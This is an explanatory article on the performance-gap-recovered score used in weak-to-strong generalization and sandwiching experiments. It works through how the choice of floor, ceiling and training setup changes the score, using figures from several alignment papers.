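# Performance gap recovered: how the choice of floor, ceiling and scale shapes the score in alignment experiments

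## What the gap-recovered score measures

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score used in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Researchers use it in experiments where a weak supervisor, either a small model or a person without expertise, has to train or check a more capable model. PGR is the share of the distance between a floor and a ceiling that the tested technique covers. The floor is usually the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is usually the strong model's score after training on correct answers. A model that ends up halfway between them has a PGR of 0.5, which many papers write as 50%.

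Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced performance gap recovered (PGR) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and later work on the same problem has largely kept it. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used PGR as the target for a team of AI research agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents raised it to 0.97, compared with the 0.23 that human researchers had reached.

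### Why a weak model supervises a strong one

Developers steer language models largely through human feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training reinforces the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code follows the instructions, or even whether it is safe to run. In 2023 no model broadly exceeded its human supervisors, so nobody could test this kind of supervision directly.

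In the experiment, a small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a much larger model stands in for the superhuman system. The hope is that the large model already has most of the relevant ability from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from a huge body of text. If so, the supervisor only needs to elicit the ability, meaning to get the model to use it, rather than teach it. The obvious risk is that the large model will instead imitate the small one, learning to predict its answers, mistakes included.

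The stand-in works with any two models and any task that has known answers, and it needs no human participants. But Burns and colleagues name two ways it may make a technique look better than it is. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, so they may copy human errors more readily than a large model today copies a small model's errors. Today's models have also been trained on a great deal of human text about the tasks in the experiments, which may make their ability easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be. A PGR of 0.8 in the laboratory therefore does not predict a PGR of 0.8 with human supervisors.

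### The three training runs

A weak-to-strong experiment needs a task, a test, and ground truth, the labels that researchers treat as correct when they score performance. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping related questions together, and then trained three models:

1. **The weak supervisor.** A small pretrained model trains on the first half with ground truth labels. Its test score is W, the floor. It then predicts answers for the second half, which it has not seen in training. These predictions are the weak labels. On the language tasks they are probabilities and not bare yes-or-no answers, so some of the supervisor's uncertainty passes to the student.
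2. **The strong student.** A large pretrained model trains on the weak labels. Its test score is S.
3. **The strong ceiling model.** The same large pretrained model, starting afresh, trains on ground truth labels. Its test score is C, the ceiling.

The test scores all three models against ground truth, including the student, which never trained on it. The third run is meant to represent the strong model's full ability at the task. That run needs ground truth, which nobody will have for the tasks researchers ultimately care about, those that people cannot evaluate. Researchers can therefore use PGR to grade a technique only on tasks that people can already mark, and any conclusion about harder tasks is an extrapolation.

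Burns and colleagues define the score with a diagram. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes the same definition as a fraction, which in the letters above is:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

The numerator, S − W, is the gain, which is what the student adds to the supervisor's performance. The denominator, C − W, is the gap. Both are in the test's units, so the units cancel. The score is also the same whether the test counts right answers or wrong ones. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, write PGR with errors in place of accuracies, as the student's reduction in error divided by the ceiling model's reduction. An error rate is 100% minus the accuracy, and the 100% cancels when one error rate is subtracted from another.

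Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The gain is 10 points, the gap is 20, and PGR is 0.50.

### What the values mean

A PGR of 0 means that the student scores the same as its supervisor. A student that copied its supervisor's answer to every test question would score 0, but so would one that corrected fifty of the supervisor's mistakes and made fifty new ones. To see whether a student is copying, researchers have to compare its answers with the supervisor's, which Burns and colleagues did separately. They found that with simple training on weak labels, students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which means that the students had picked up some of the errors.

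A score of 1 means the student answered as many questions correctly as the model trained on ground truth, though the two models may have been right about different questions.

The score usually falls between these two values, but the formula doesn't require it to. In the original experiments it was almost always positive. A negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports many negative scores from experiments in which the supervisor labeled unfamiliar data. The supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, had trained on ordinary photographs and had to label versions degraded by effects such as blur, noise and fog. The student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of degradation. In one version of the experiment, where the images looked as if seen through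 patterned glass, the supervisor got 9.56% right, the student 7.82% and the ceiling model 31.80%, for a PGR of about −0.08.

A value above 1 means that the student beat the ceiling. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B on answers generated by the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct. They kept the answers on which the small model was most consistent, then had the trained student answer the discarded questions and added its most consistent answers to the training set. The final student reached a PGR of 1.205 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and a pair of Deepseek models reached 1.268 on the harder MATH problems. Both students outscored the same large models trained on correct answers, which is a good result for the technique but also shows that the ceiling was not the best the strong models could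 do. A slight overshoot may be no more than noise. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for example, students trained with one method beat the strong reference by an average of 0.11 points when tested on the kind of data they had trained on.

PGR also doesn't show whether weak supervision was better than using the available ground truth labels directly. The supervisor needed some of these labels for its own training, and a developer could have trained the strong model on them instead. Dong and colleagues therefore report a second ratio, which divides the error of a strong model trained on those few true labels by the error of the student. A ratio above 1 means the student has the lower error. In one of their synthetic tasks, the student outperformed its supervisor, so its PGR was positive, but the strong model trained on the true labels did better still.

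### Sandwiching

The same arithmetic applies to experiments with people. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts use a model to try to reach expert-level judgements. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed the design from an earlier, untested proposal. The name comes from the choice of task, on which the model should be more capable than the non-experts and less capable than the experts. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Experts take part only at the end, to judge how well the group did. In PGR terms, the non-expert working alone gives W, the non-expert working with the model gives S, and the expert gives C. Bowman and colleagues also allow a simpler version in which existing test labels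 replace the experts. The labels are enough to measure W and S, but C can't be measured directly without experts. Experiments in which models debate in front of a judge have the same structure, with the unaided judge as the floor.

### How far each input moves the score

In the invented example, W = 60, S = 70, C = 80 and PGR is 0.50. If the researchers train the ceiling model more carefully and it reaches 85, the gain is still 10 points, but the gap grows to 25 and PGR falls to 0.40. If the ceiling stays at 80 but the researchers measure the supervisor in a less favourable way that puts the floor at 50, the gain becomes 20 points, the gap becomes 30, and PGR rises to 0.67. The student is the same model in all three cases, with the same answers and a score of 70, but a reader who saw only the ratios might well think they came from three techniques of different quality.

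A little calculus gives the size of these effects. S appears only in the numerator, so each extra point of S raises PGR by

1 / (C − W).

C appears only in the denominator. Differentiating gives −(S − W) / (C − W)², and since (S − W) / (C − W) is PGR itself, the rate is

−PGR / (C − W).

W appears in both places. The quotient rule gives −(C − S) / (C − W)². The fraction (C − S) / (C − W) is the part of the gap that the student has not covered, or 1 − PGR, so the rate is

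−(1 − PGR) / (C − W).

The table applies the formulas to two gaps. All entries are our calculations.

| Gap | PGR | Change per point of S | Change per point of W | Change per point of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.045 | −0.005 |
| 20 points | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 20 points | 0.9 | +0.05 | −0.005 | −0.045 |
| 5 points | 0.1 | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| 5 points | 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
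| 5 points | 0.9 | +0.20 | −0.02 | −0.18 |

When a technique recovers little of the gap, an error in the floor changes the score more than an equal error in the ceiling, nine times as much at a PGR of 0.1. The ceiling matters more when the technique recovers nearly everything, by the same factor at 0.9. Any error changes the score more when the gap is small. Someone checking a reported PGR of 0.95 should therefore look first at how the researchers trained the ceiling model, and someone checking a 0.05 should look first at the supervisor.

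The rates for W and C hold exactly only for very small changes, because moving either endpoint also changes the gap. In the invented example, the ceiling's rate of −0.025 per point predicts a fall in PGR of 0.125 for the five-point rise, but the actual fall was 0.10. An error in only one score distorts PGR, but a test that scores all three models two points too high does not, because the three rates add up to zero.

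Raising the floor or the ceiling lowers PGR when the score is between 0 and 1, but outside that range one of these effects reverses. If the student has beaten the ceiling, a higher floor raises PGR. If the student has fallen below its supervisor, a higher ceiling brings the negative score closer to zero, so the failure looks milder even though the student has not improved.

A small gap between the supervisor and the ceiling can greatly magnify a loss. In one text classification experiment by Jeon and colleagues, on Amazon reviews, the supervisor scored 69.74%, the ceiling model scored 71.33%, and a student trained with a Bayesian method for combining several supervisors scored 66.29%. The student's loss of 3.45 points is about twice the loss on the glass-blurred images, but its reported PGR of −2.18 is about 28 times as far below zero, because the gap was only 1.59 points. Over a gap of 20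 points, the same loss would have given a PGR of −0.17 (our calculation).

A small gap magnifies gains in the same way. On GSM8K, Shi and colleagues raised the Llama student's accuracy from 75.20% with ordinary weak-to-strong training to 81.50% with their full method, and PGR rose from 0.07 to 1.205. Those figures imply a floor near 74.8% and a ceiling near 80.4%, a gap of about 5.6 points (our calculation), so an improvement of 6.3 points took the student from just above the floor to past the ceiling.

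### When the division changes a comparison

Much of the literature uses PGR to rank techniques, and for one common kind of ranking the division does no work. Take a single model pair, meaning one weak supervisor and one strong student, with one test and fixed values of W and C. Technique A produces a student that scores S_A, and technique B one that scores S_B. Subtracting one PGR from the other, the floor cancels in the numerator:

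PGR_A − PGR_B = (S_A − S_B) / (C − W)

As long as the ceiling is above the floor, the denominator is a positive constant, so techniques rank in the same order by PGR as by raw score. A researcher who only wants to know which technique works best on this pair can compare accuracies and skip the ceiling run.

Reporting PGR instead of accuracy does change how large an improvement sounds. Jeon and colleagues compare RAVEN, their method for learning how much weight to give each of several supervisors, with a plain average of the supervisors' predictions. Across three image datasets, RAVEN raised mean accuracy from 49.70% to 51.54%. They describe this as an improvement of 3.7% in accuracy and 55% in PGR. The second figure is so much larger for the same students mainly because PGR is measured from the floor, which averaged 45.64%, while accuracy is measured from zero.

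The ranking result requires fixed endpoints, but these can vary unnoticed within a single table. On FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, Jeon and colleagues report 29.46% accuracy for RAVEN with three supervisors and 28.70% for a rival method, co-supervised learning. Yet RAVEN has the lower PGR, 0.101 against 0.132. The likely reason is that the two methods have different floors. For methods with several supervisors, Jeon and colleagues set W to the average accuracy of the supervisors each method used, and those for co-supervised learning included specialists trained on only part of the data. By our calculation, a floor of about 24.0% for co-supervised learning, against 26.2% for the ordinary supervisor in the table, would account for its score. RAVEN produced the more accurate student, but co-supervised learning recovered more of the gap, probably from poorer supervisors, so which method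 is better depends on which of these results matters for the question being asked.

Dividing by the gap makes results easier to compare across model pairs, tasks or studies than raw scores are. A 10-point gain recovers the whole gap if the gap is 10 points, but only a quarter of it if the gap is 40. Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and a reward modelling task, in which a model predicts which of several chatbot answers people will prefer. With simple training on weak labels, PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students on the language tasks but only about 0.1 on reward modelling, a contrast that accuracies alone would have shown less directly.

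The chess puzzles show the same thing within one task. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student model got larger, while the students' accuracy flattened out. With W fixed and S barely changing, PGR can fall substantially only if C rises. The larger students therefore did about as well as the smaller ones but left more of their ability unused.

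## Choosing the floor in weak-to-strong experiments

Weak-to-strong papers usually set the floor at the weak supervisor's score, as Burns and colleagues did. There are at least three other options, and the choice can greatly change the same student's score. Suppose that on a test of yes-or-no questions the supervisor scores W = 60, the student S = 75 and the ceiling model C = 80. The strong model scores Z = 72 zero-shot, meaning from a prompt alone, with no training and no examples. It scores 77 when trained only on the correct labels used to train the supervisor. The table shows the PGR we calculated with each floor in place of W.

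| Floor | Question it suits | Floor value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Has the student learned anything about the task? | 50 | 0.83 |
| Weak supervisor | Does the student surpass its overseer? | 60 | 0.75 |
| Strong model, zero-shot | Did training on weak labels add to what a prompt already gets? | 72 | 0.375 |
| Strong model trained on the few correct labels | Was weak supervision a better use of those labels than direct training? | 77 | −0.67 |

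The choice of floor affects whether a result looks good and how one model pair compares with another, but it doesn't change how techniques rank on a single model pair as long as the same floor is used for all of them.

### Random guessing

Burns and colleagues turned their 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. Guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, and close to zero on mathematics problems where the model has to produce the answer itself.

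With a random floor, a student can score above zero without improving on its supervisor. In the example above, a student that copied all of its supervisor's answers would score 0.33. The random floor is more useful as a check on the raw scores, especially on tests where nobody can work out the chance level in advance.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, gives an example from reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error. Keshari trained agents on 200 levels of each of eight ProcGen games, which are simple video games with program-generated levels, and compared them on 100 new levels with an agent that chose its actions at random. The random agent averaged 3.28 points in coinrun and −2.66 in fruitbot, so a score of zero doesn't mean the same thing in every game. The trained agents scored about the same in coinrun (5.72) and miner (5.93), but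 the random agent averaged only 1.17 in miner, so the trained agents' gain over chance was about twice as large there. In heist, the trained agents' average of 2.88 was not distinguishable from the random agent's 3.15.

The random floor also revealed a problem with testing agents by always taking their most probable action. In miner, the trained agents scored 0.60 this way, which is below chance. The same agents scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities.

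### What the student could already do

The usual floor leaves out the strong model's own starting point. The gain over the supervisor splits into two parts at Z:

S − W = (Z − W) + (S − Z)

In the example, prompting alone accounts for 12 points of the strong model's 15-point gain, and training on weak labels adds the other 3. Because the gap is 20 points, prompting alone would give a PGR of 0.60, and training raises it by 0.15 to 0.75. The prompted model is still 8 points below its ceiling, and training recovers 3 of those 8 points, which gives the 0.375 in the table.

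The choice of floor can reverse a comparison between model pairs. Suppose a second pair has the same supervisor and ceiling scores, 60 and 80, but a zero-shot score of 62 and a student that reaches 70. Its PGR is 0.50, against 0.75 for the first pair. Measured from the zero-shot floor, the second pair scores 0.44 and the first 0.375 (our calculations). Weak supervision improved the second student more, and the first pair had the higher PGR because its student had a higher zero-shot score.

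This arithmetic does not trace where each correct answer came from. Training changes the whole model, so a student may stop answering correctly some questions that it could answer from a prompt and start answering others, and S − Z is the net result of these losses and gains.

Training on weak labels can leave a strong model worse at a task than it was before. In the chess puzzles in Burns and colleagues' experiments, the model has to find the best move in a position. The models' pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so a large model could solve some of the puzzles without further training, and zero-shot performance improved with model size. After training on the weak labels, some of the strong students with much weaker supervisors scored below the same model's zero-shot score. PGR doesn't necessarily reveal this loss. If the student in the example had scored 68,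 its PGR would still be 0.40, although the training had lowered its score by 4 points (our calculation).

Such a loss may have causes other than wrong labels. Burns and colleagues also trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. These models generally beat the zero-shot baseline on the whole test, but did about the same or slightly worse on the hardest puzzles.

On language tasks, the zero-shot floor matters most for the largest models. Burns and colleagues were concerned that high PGRs might simply mean that the knowledge was easy to elicit, so they compared prompting with fine-tuning (further training on the task) on seven of their datasets, using correct labels throughout. They tried zero-shot prompts and few-shot prompts with five solved examples. Both gave poor accuracy at most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest models, where few-shot prompting became competitive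 with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. The knowledge was therefore often easy to elicit from the largest models.

PGR on the language tasks also rose with student size. Zero-shot performance rose too, so some of the increase in PGR may come from Z − W, but the PGR curves alone can't show how much.

Few-shot prompts can also use weak labels. When the five examples had the supervisor's answers instead of the correct ones, prompting the largest students worked as well as or better than ordinary fine-tuning on a whole dataset of weak labels. Fine-tuning still generally did better than prompting when Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own confident predictions even where they contradict the weak labels.

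### A score built on the zero-shot floor

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, chose the zero-shot floor from the outset. They asked whether a model can learn to answer hard questions from easy ones that people can label correctly. Their measure, supervision gap recovered, is

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard test questions. "Easy" and "Hard" are a model's scores after learning from easy and hard examples, respectively, and "Unsupervised" is its zero-shot score. Hase and colleagues rejected the weaker model as a floor because, in their experiments, the strong model did far better without supervision than a weaker model did with it.

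Llama 2 70B usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap with easy examples, across four sets of science, mathematics and general knowledge questions. It recovered less when the examples were very easy. On college-level science questions, it recovered 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

Hase and colleagues' score of 70% on this measure would be higher if they had used a floor below the zero-shot score, such as the score of a weaker supervised model. But they trained on correct labels, while a weak-to-strong student trains on labels that include its supervisor's mistakes, so the two kinds of experiment shouldn't be ranked together.

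The zero-shot floor depends on the prompt, so a poor prompt lowers Z and makes the training look more valuable. Some of S − Z may also come from the student learning the answer format. Hase and colleagues tested for this by giving the model trivially simple examples in the right format. Performance still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format alone did not explain their results.

Today's zero-shot scores may also be too high to serve as a good floor. Burns and colleagues conjecture that human text about these tasks in the pretraining data helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning. If so, a small S − Z today would understate what weak supervision could add later, when the knowledge is superhuman and harder to elicit with a prompt.

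Some models have no zero-shot score. In one of Burns and colleagues' experiments, the old image classifier AlexNet supervised a vision model that had learned from unlabeled images. Nobody can prompt such a model to name what is in a picture, but after training on AlexNet's labels, it classified images much better than AlexNet did.

### The few correct labels

The last row of the table compares the student with the same strong model trained directly on the supervisor's correct labels. Dong and colleagues call their ratio for this comparison the outperforming ratio (OPR):

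OPR = error of the strong model trained on the few correct labels / error of the weakly supervised student

They define error as the expected squared distance from the true value. If we use error rates instead, the example at the start of this section gives 23 / 25, or 0.92 (our calculation). The student closed three quarters of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling, but a developer who had the correct labels would have done better to train on them directly. Dong and colleagues note that direct training would also save computation.

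The ratio contradicts a positive PGR whenever the student scores above its supervisor but below a model trained directly on a few labels. The range of scores where this can happen is narrower when PGR is high, because direct training on a few labels will rarely beat the ceiling model, which trains on many more. At a PGR of 0.95, direct training would have to score in the top 5% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. At 0.20, it could score anywhere in the top 80%, so comparing the student with direct training matters more when PGR is low but positive.

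Dong and colleagues found this contradiction in a synthetic task where the features used by the two models overlapped heavily. When the overlap was small, the student could beat both its supervisor and the directly trained model if it had enough weak labels, but this advantage disappeared as the number of correct labels grew. They found a similar trend when models estimated people's ages from photographs. More correct labels improved every model, but the directly trained model improved faster than the student and could overtake it with enough labels.

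How many labels are enough depends partly on their price. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) sets a notional price of $1 for a correct label and 10 cents for a weak one. Mallen and Belrose trained Llama 3 8B on different mixtures of the two, with weak labels from the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B. On average over five tasks, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64. Between $256 and $512, many weak labels and some correct ones worked best, and from $1,024, buying only correct labels did. These budgets exclude the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak model.

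Larger models seem to need fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, neither 256 nor 1,024 correct labels reliably brought out Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but the same numbers brought out most of Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten, though Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's earlier training of the model may have helped. If the pattern holds, this floor will rise as strong models grow, and it will be harder to beat with weak labels.

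The same problem arose before weak-to-strong experiments existed, in weakly supervised learning, where models train on cheap, noisy labels, often with elaborate methods for coping with the noise. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found in *Weaker Than You Think* that these methods relied heavily on a small set of clean labels for validation, the step in which researchers check a model during development. Training directly on the clean labels mostly eliminated the methods' advantage, even with only five examples per class. The same objection applies to any weak-to-strong method that uses correct labels to choose its settings.

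Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the supervisor represents. If a developer has the correct labels, they could train the strong model on them directly, and a technique should have to beat that. But the small model often stands in for a human whose judgement came from somewhere else, and researchers use the correct labels only to make the small model about as good as that human. On a task that nobody can evaluate, there would be no correct labels to train the strong model on. Many practical cases lie in between, with a few expensive expert labels and many cheap, unreliable ones, and there it makes sense to report the outperforming ratio alongside PGR.

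### When the supervisor is badly trained

A supervisor may have low accuracy because the model is small, which is what the experiment intends, or because it was trained on too few labels or its training stopped too early. Poor training lowers the floor, which raises PGR, but it also puts more mistakes into the weak labels, which usually lowers the student's accuracy and therefore PGR.

Which effect is larger depends on how much the student loses when the supervisor gets worse. PGR stays the same if the student loses exactly (1 − PGR) points for each point the supervisor loses, and it rises if the student loses less. In the running example, where PGR is 0.75, suppose careless training lowers the supervisor's score from 60 to 50. The student can then lose up to 2.5 points before PGR falls. If the student drops from 75 to 74, PGR rises from 0.75 to 0.80, although both models have become worse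 (our calculation).

In the age estimation experiment, the student's error fell as Dong and colleagues gave the supervisor more correct labels, but its PGR fell too. Adding random noise to the training labels raised PGR, both there and in tests of image and sentiment classification. A student can average out many of the random errors its supervisor picked up from noisy data, so the more of these errors there are, the more there is to recover. Researchers could therefore raise PGR by training the supervisor on less or worse data.

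The effect can also run the other way. Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with supervisor size on both the language tasks and the chess puzzles, so better supervisors went with higher scores. Readers therefore can't correct for a poor supervisor by lowering the score. They need to know how the researchers trained the supervisor and on how many labels.

The zero-shot floor does not have this problem, because the supervisor's training does not affect it. When the student in the example drops from 75 to 74, its score measured from the zero-shot floor falls from 0.375 to 0.25 (our calculation), which is at least the right direction.

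### The case for the supervisor's score

Despite these problems, there is a reason to keep the supervisor as the floor. A weak-to-strong experiment tests whether an overseer can get better performance from a model than the overseer could achieve alone, which means comparing S with W. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines success this way, as a student with a lower error than its supervisor's.

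Yao and colleagues applied the definition to hundreds of checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, from two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students surpassed their supervisors only when made from later checkpoints, with a fairly distinct transition between failure and success. They also proved, for a simplified mathematical model of a hard task, that a strong model without pretraining does worse than the weak supervisor even if it trains on correct labels.

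Weak supervision works because of what the student already knows, which is an argument against always subtracting that knowledge from the score. A zero-shot floor counts only the improvement over what prompting achieves, but an overseer who gets good answers by prompting has still got more from the model than they could produce themselves. This objection has less force when the claim is about a particular training technique, since the technique shouldn't be credited with answers the model could give without it.

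Using the supervisor's score as the floor also reveals failures that a lower floor would hide. If the student in the example had scored 58, it would get 0.27 with the random floor, which looks like a modest success. With the supervisor's score as the floor, its PGR would be −0.10, meaning the developer would have been better off using the supervisor (our calculations). In the experiments by Jeon and colleagues, students scored below their supervisors on 11 of the 19 kinds of image degradation.

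The supervisor should therefore remain the standard floor, with the zero-shot score reported beside it in the test's own units. If a paper reports W, Z, S and C, readers can calculate both scores and see how much of the gain was there before training. When the strong model can take a prompt, this requires only one extra run of the test and no further training.

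## Choosing the ceiling in weak-to-strong experiments

Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as "everything the strong model knows" about the task. The strong model's score after training on ground truth is an estimate of this, and it is more likely to be too low than too high. A run that reaches 80% shows that the model can score about 80%, but a better run might have reached 85%.

The estimated ceiling can change substantially with the training method, even when the model and the correct answers stay the same. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations and leave the model unchanged. With ground truth labels, the probes averaged 72% on a subset of the language tasks, while fine-tuning the whole model averaged 82%. If a supervisor scored 62% on these tasks and its student scored 70%, PGR would be 0.80 with the probe as the ceiling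 and 0.40 with the fine-tuned model (our calculations).

The ceiling also depends on the form of the training answers. On GSM8K, Shi and colleagues' strong model scored 80.36% after training on correct step-by-step solutions, but only 30.93% after training on the final answers alone.

Burns and colleagues also measured the gap between the 72% from probing and the 82% from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels, then trained a probe on its activations with ground truth. The probe averaged 78%, which they describe as closing 60% of the gap. This percentage is calculated the same way as PGR, but it is not a weak-to-strong result. Both endpoints come from the same strong model, so no weak supervisor sets the floor, and the probe learned from correct labels. Training on weak labels did make the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, but the model's own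 answers after that training were noticeably less accurate than the probe's.

An undertrained ceiling inflates PGR by a fixed factor. If the true gap is G points and the ceiling run falls d points short of what the model could reach, every PGR on that model pair comes out too high by a factor of

G / (G − d).

With a true gap of 20 points, a ceiling that is 2 points too low inflates PGR by 11%, and one that is 5 points too low inflates it by 33%. With a true gap of 5 points, a ceiling that is 2 points too low inflates it by 67% (our calculations). This error doesn't change how techniques rank on one pair, but it does affect claims that a technique recovers nearly all of a model's ability. It also affects comparisons between pairs if researchers trained one ceiling more carefully than the other.

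### What should match

A researcher who wants to measure the strong model's full capability needs the best ceiling run they can manage. Measuring how much the wrong labels reduce performance instead requires a ceiling model trained like the student in every respect except the labels. PGR is easier to interpret with this matched ceiling, because any shortfall is then due to the labels. For the match to hold, the ceiling and the student need the same base model, amount of data, tuning effort, extra training stages and stopping rule.

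The student and the ceiling should start from the same pretrained model. Shi and colleagues trained both from the base version of Llama 3 70B. If they had used Meta's instruction-tuned version as the ceiling, the gap between student and ceiling would have reflected Meta's additional training as well as the effect of weak labels.

The student and the ceiling should also be trained on the same amount of data. When Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to supervise newer vision models, they trained probes on 40,000 images, about 40 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For the larger vision model, AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.415. A ceiling trained on far more images would probably have scored higher, but PGR would then have fallen partly because the student had fewer images. The exception is when the technique itself discards some of the training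 questions, as Shi and colleagues' filter does. The ceiling should then be trained on the full set, since any harm from discarding questions should count against the technique.

Tuning effort is harder to check. If researchers try twenty settings for the student and one for the ceiling, they compare the student's best run with an ordinary ceiling run, and PGR can rise even if the technique does nothing. Burns and colleagues limited this problem by tuning their methods only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 language datasets.

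The rule for when to stop training the student has a large effect on PGR. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped training according to the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels. They also tried stopping when the student scored best on the ground truth test labels, which they call cheating because nobody would have those labels in the situation the experiment represents. This raised PGR by about 10 percentage points over the ordinary rule, and by about 15 over training to the end.

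The student loses accuracy late in training because it starts to learn its supervisor's errors. The ceiling model trains on correct labels, so it may keep improving after the student has peaked. Stopping both after the same number of steps could therefore leave the ceiling model undertrained. It is fairer to choose each model's stopping point using held-out labels of the kind it trains on, which are weak labels for the student and correct labels for the ceiling model.

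### Extra training stages

Some techniques add a stage of training that would improve almost any model. In the reward modelling task, Burns and colleagues tried one called generative fine-tuning. Before training on preferences, the strong model learned to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers. The data included the answers that people ranked worst and did not show which answers they preferred, so in principle the stage revealed none of the preference labels. Burns and colleagues note that some of the answers may have come from humans or stronger models, which could still have helped the strong model.

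Generative fine-tuning improved the students, but it also improved models trained on ground truth. Burns and colleagues therefore retrained the ceiling with the same fine-tuning added. Even against this higher ceiling, PGR was about 10 to 20 percentage points higher than without generative fine-tuning. When they also cheated by using ground-truth labels to decide when to stop training, PGR reached about 30% to 40%.

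PGR also depends on the floor, so retraining the ceiling alone is not enough. Suppose an extra stage adds 4 points to any model that gets it and has no other effect. The scores in this table are invented, and we calculated the PGRs from them.

| Which models get the extra stage | W | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 62 | 80 | 0.10 |
| Student only | 60 | 66 | 80 | 0.30 |
| Student and ceiling | 60 | 66 | 84 | 0.25 |
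| All three | 64 | 66 | 84 | 0.10 |

In the third row, the student is 18 points below the ceiling, as it was without the extra stage, but its PGR has risen from 0.10 to 0.25. The score rises because the general improvement from the stage counts as a gain over a supervisor that did not receive it. The score returns to 0.10 only when all three models get the stage.

Burns and colleagues also ran this last comparison, giving the extra stage to both supervisors and students, and PGR still improved. Generative fine-tuning therefore seems to have helped students learn more from weak labels, as well as making the models better at the task in general.

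The ceiling run should include any change to the student's training that would also help a model trained on correct labels. The confidence loss helps a student override wrong labels, which a model with correct labels has much less need to do. It was therefore reasonable for Burns and colleagues to compare students trained with the confidence loss against the ordinary ceiling.

### Scores above 1

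If the ceiling captured all of the strong model's existing ability, a student could beat it only by acquiring some new ability. Shi and colleagues report a PGR of 1.268 on the MATH problems with a pair of Deepseek models. The supervisor scored 11.4%, the ceiling model 19.6% and the best student 21.8%. On the 500-question test, each question counts for 0.2 points of accuracy, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only 8.2 points, so one more correct answer from the student raises PGR by about 0.024. The student answered 109 questions correctly and the ceiling model 98, so 11 questions account for the whole excess over 1 (our calculations).

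There are three possible explanations: chance, a ceiling that was too low, or a method that gave the student a new ability.

Shi and colleagues provide a way to check for chance, because they also scored the same models on a test of 5,000 MATH questions.

| Test | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions | 11.4% | 19.6% | 21.8% | 1.268 |
| 5,000 questions | 9.34% | 20.12% | 20.9% | 1.072 |

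Shi and colleagues attribute the lower PGR on the larger test to the supervisor's lower score. A lower floor does reduce PGR when the student has beaten the ceiling, but here it explains only about a quarter of the fall. If only the supervisor's score had changed, PGR would have been 1.214 (our calculation). The rest of the fall came from the student's lead over the ceiling, which shrank from 2.2 points to 0.78. The 0.78-point lead is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues scored 13 versions of the student on both tests, each with different filter settings. Seven beat the ceiling on the smaller test, and three beat it on the larger one.

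Chance variation in the students' scores is a less convincing explanation for the Llama results on GSM8K, where 10 of the 16 students trained with the full two-stage method beat the ceiling. But these results are not independent, because every comparison used the same ceiling score. If that score was low by chance, it would have raised all of the PGRs. Training the ceiling model several times with different random seeds would show whether this happened.

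Better evidence that the ceiling was too low is that the students had a second stage of training, which the ceiling model lacked. This stage added the discarded questions to their training data, labelled with an already trained student's answers, while the ceiling model trained only on correct labels.

On GSM8K, none of the eight Llama students that had only the first stage beat the ceiling. On the larger MATH test, none of the three first-stage Deepseek students beat the ceiling, while three of the ten second-stage students did. A few first-stage students did beat the ceiling on the 500-question test, but the only Deepseek student among them fell slightly behind it on the larger test. Shi and colleagues also tried 24 combinations of filter settings for the Llama students on GSM8K, and choosing the best of so many would favour the student even if the stages had matched.

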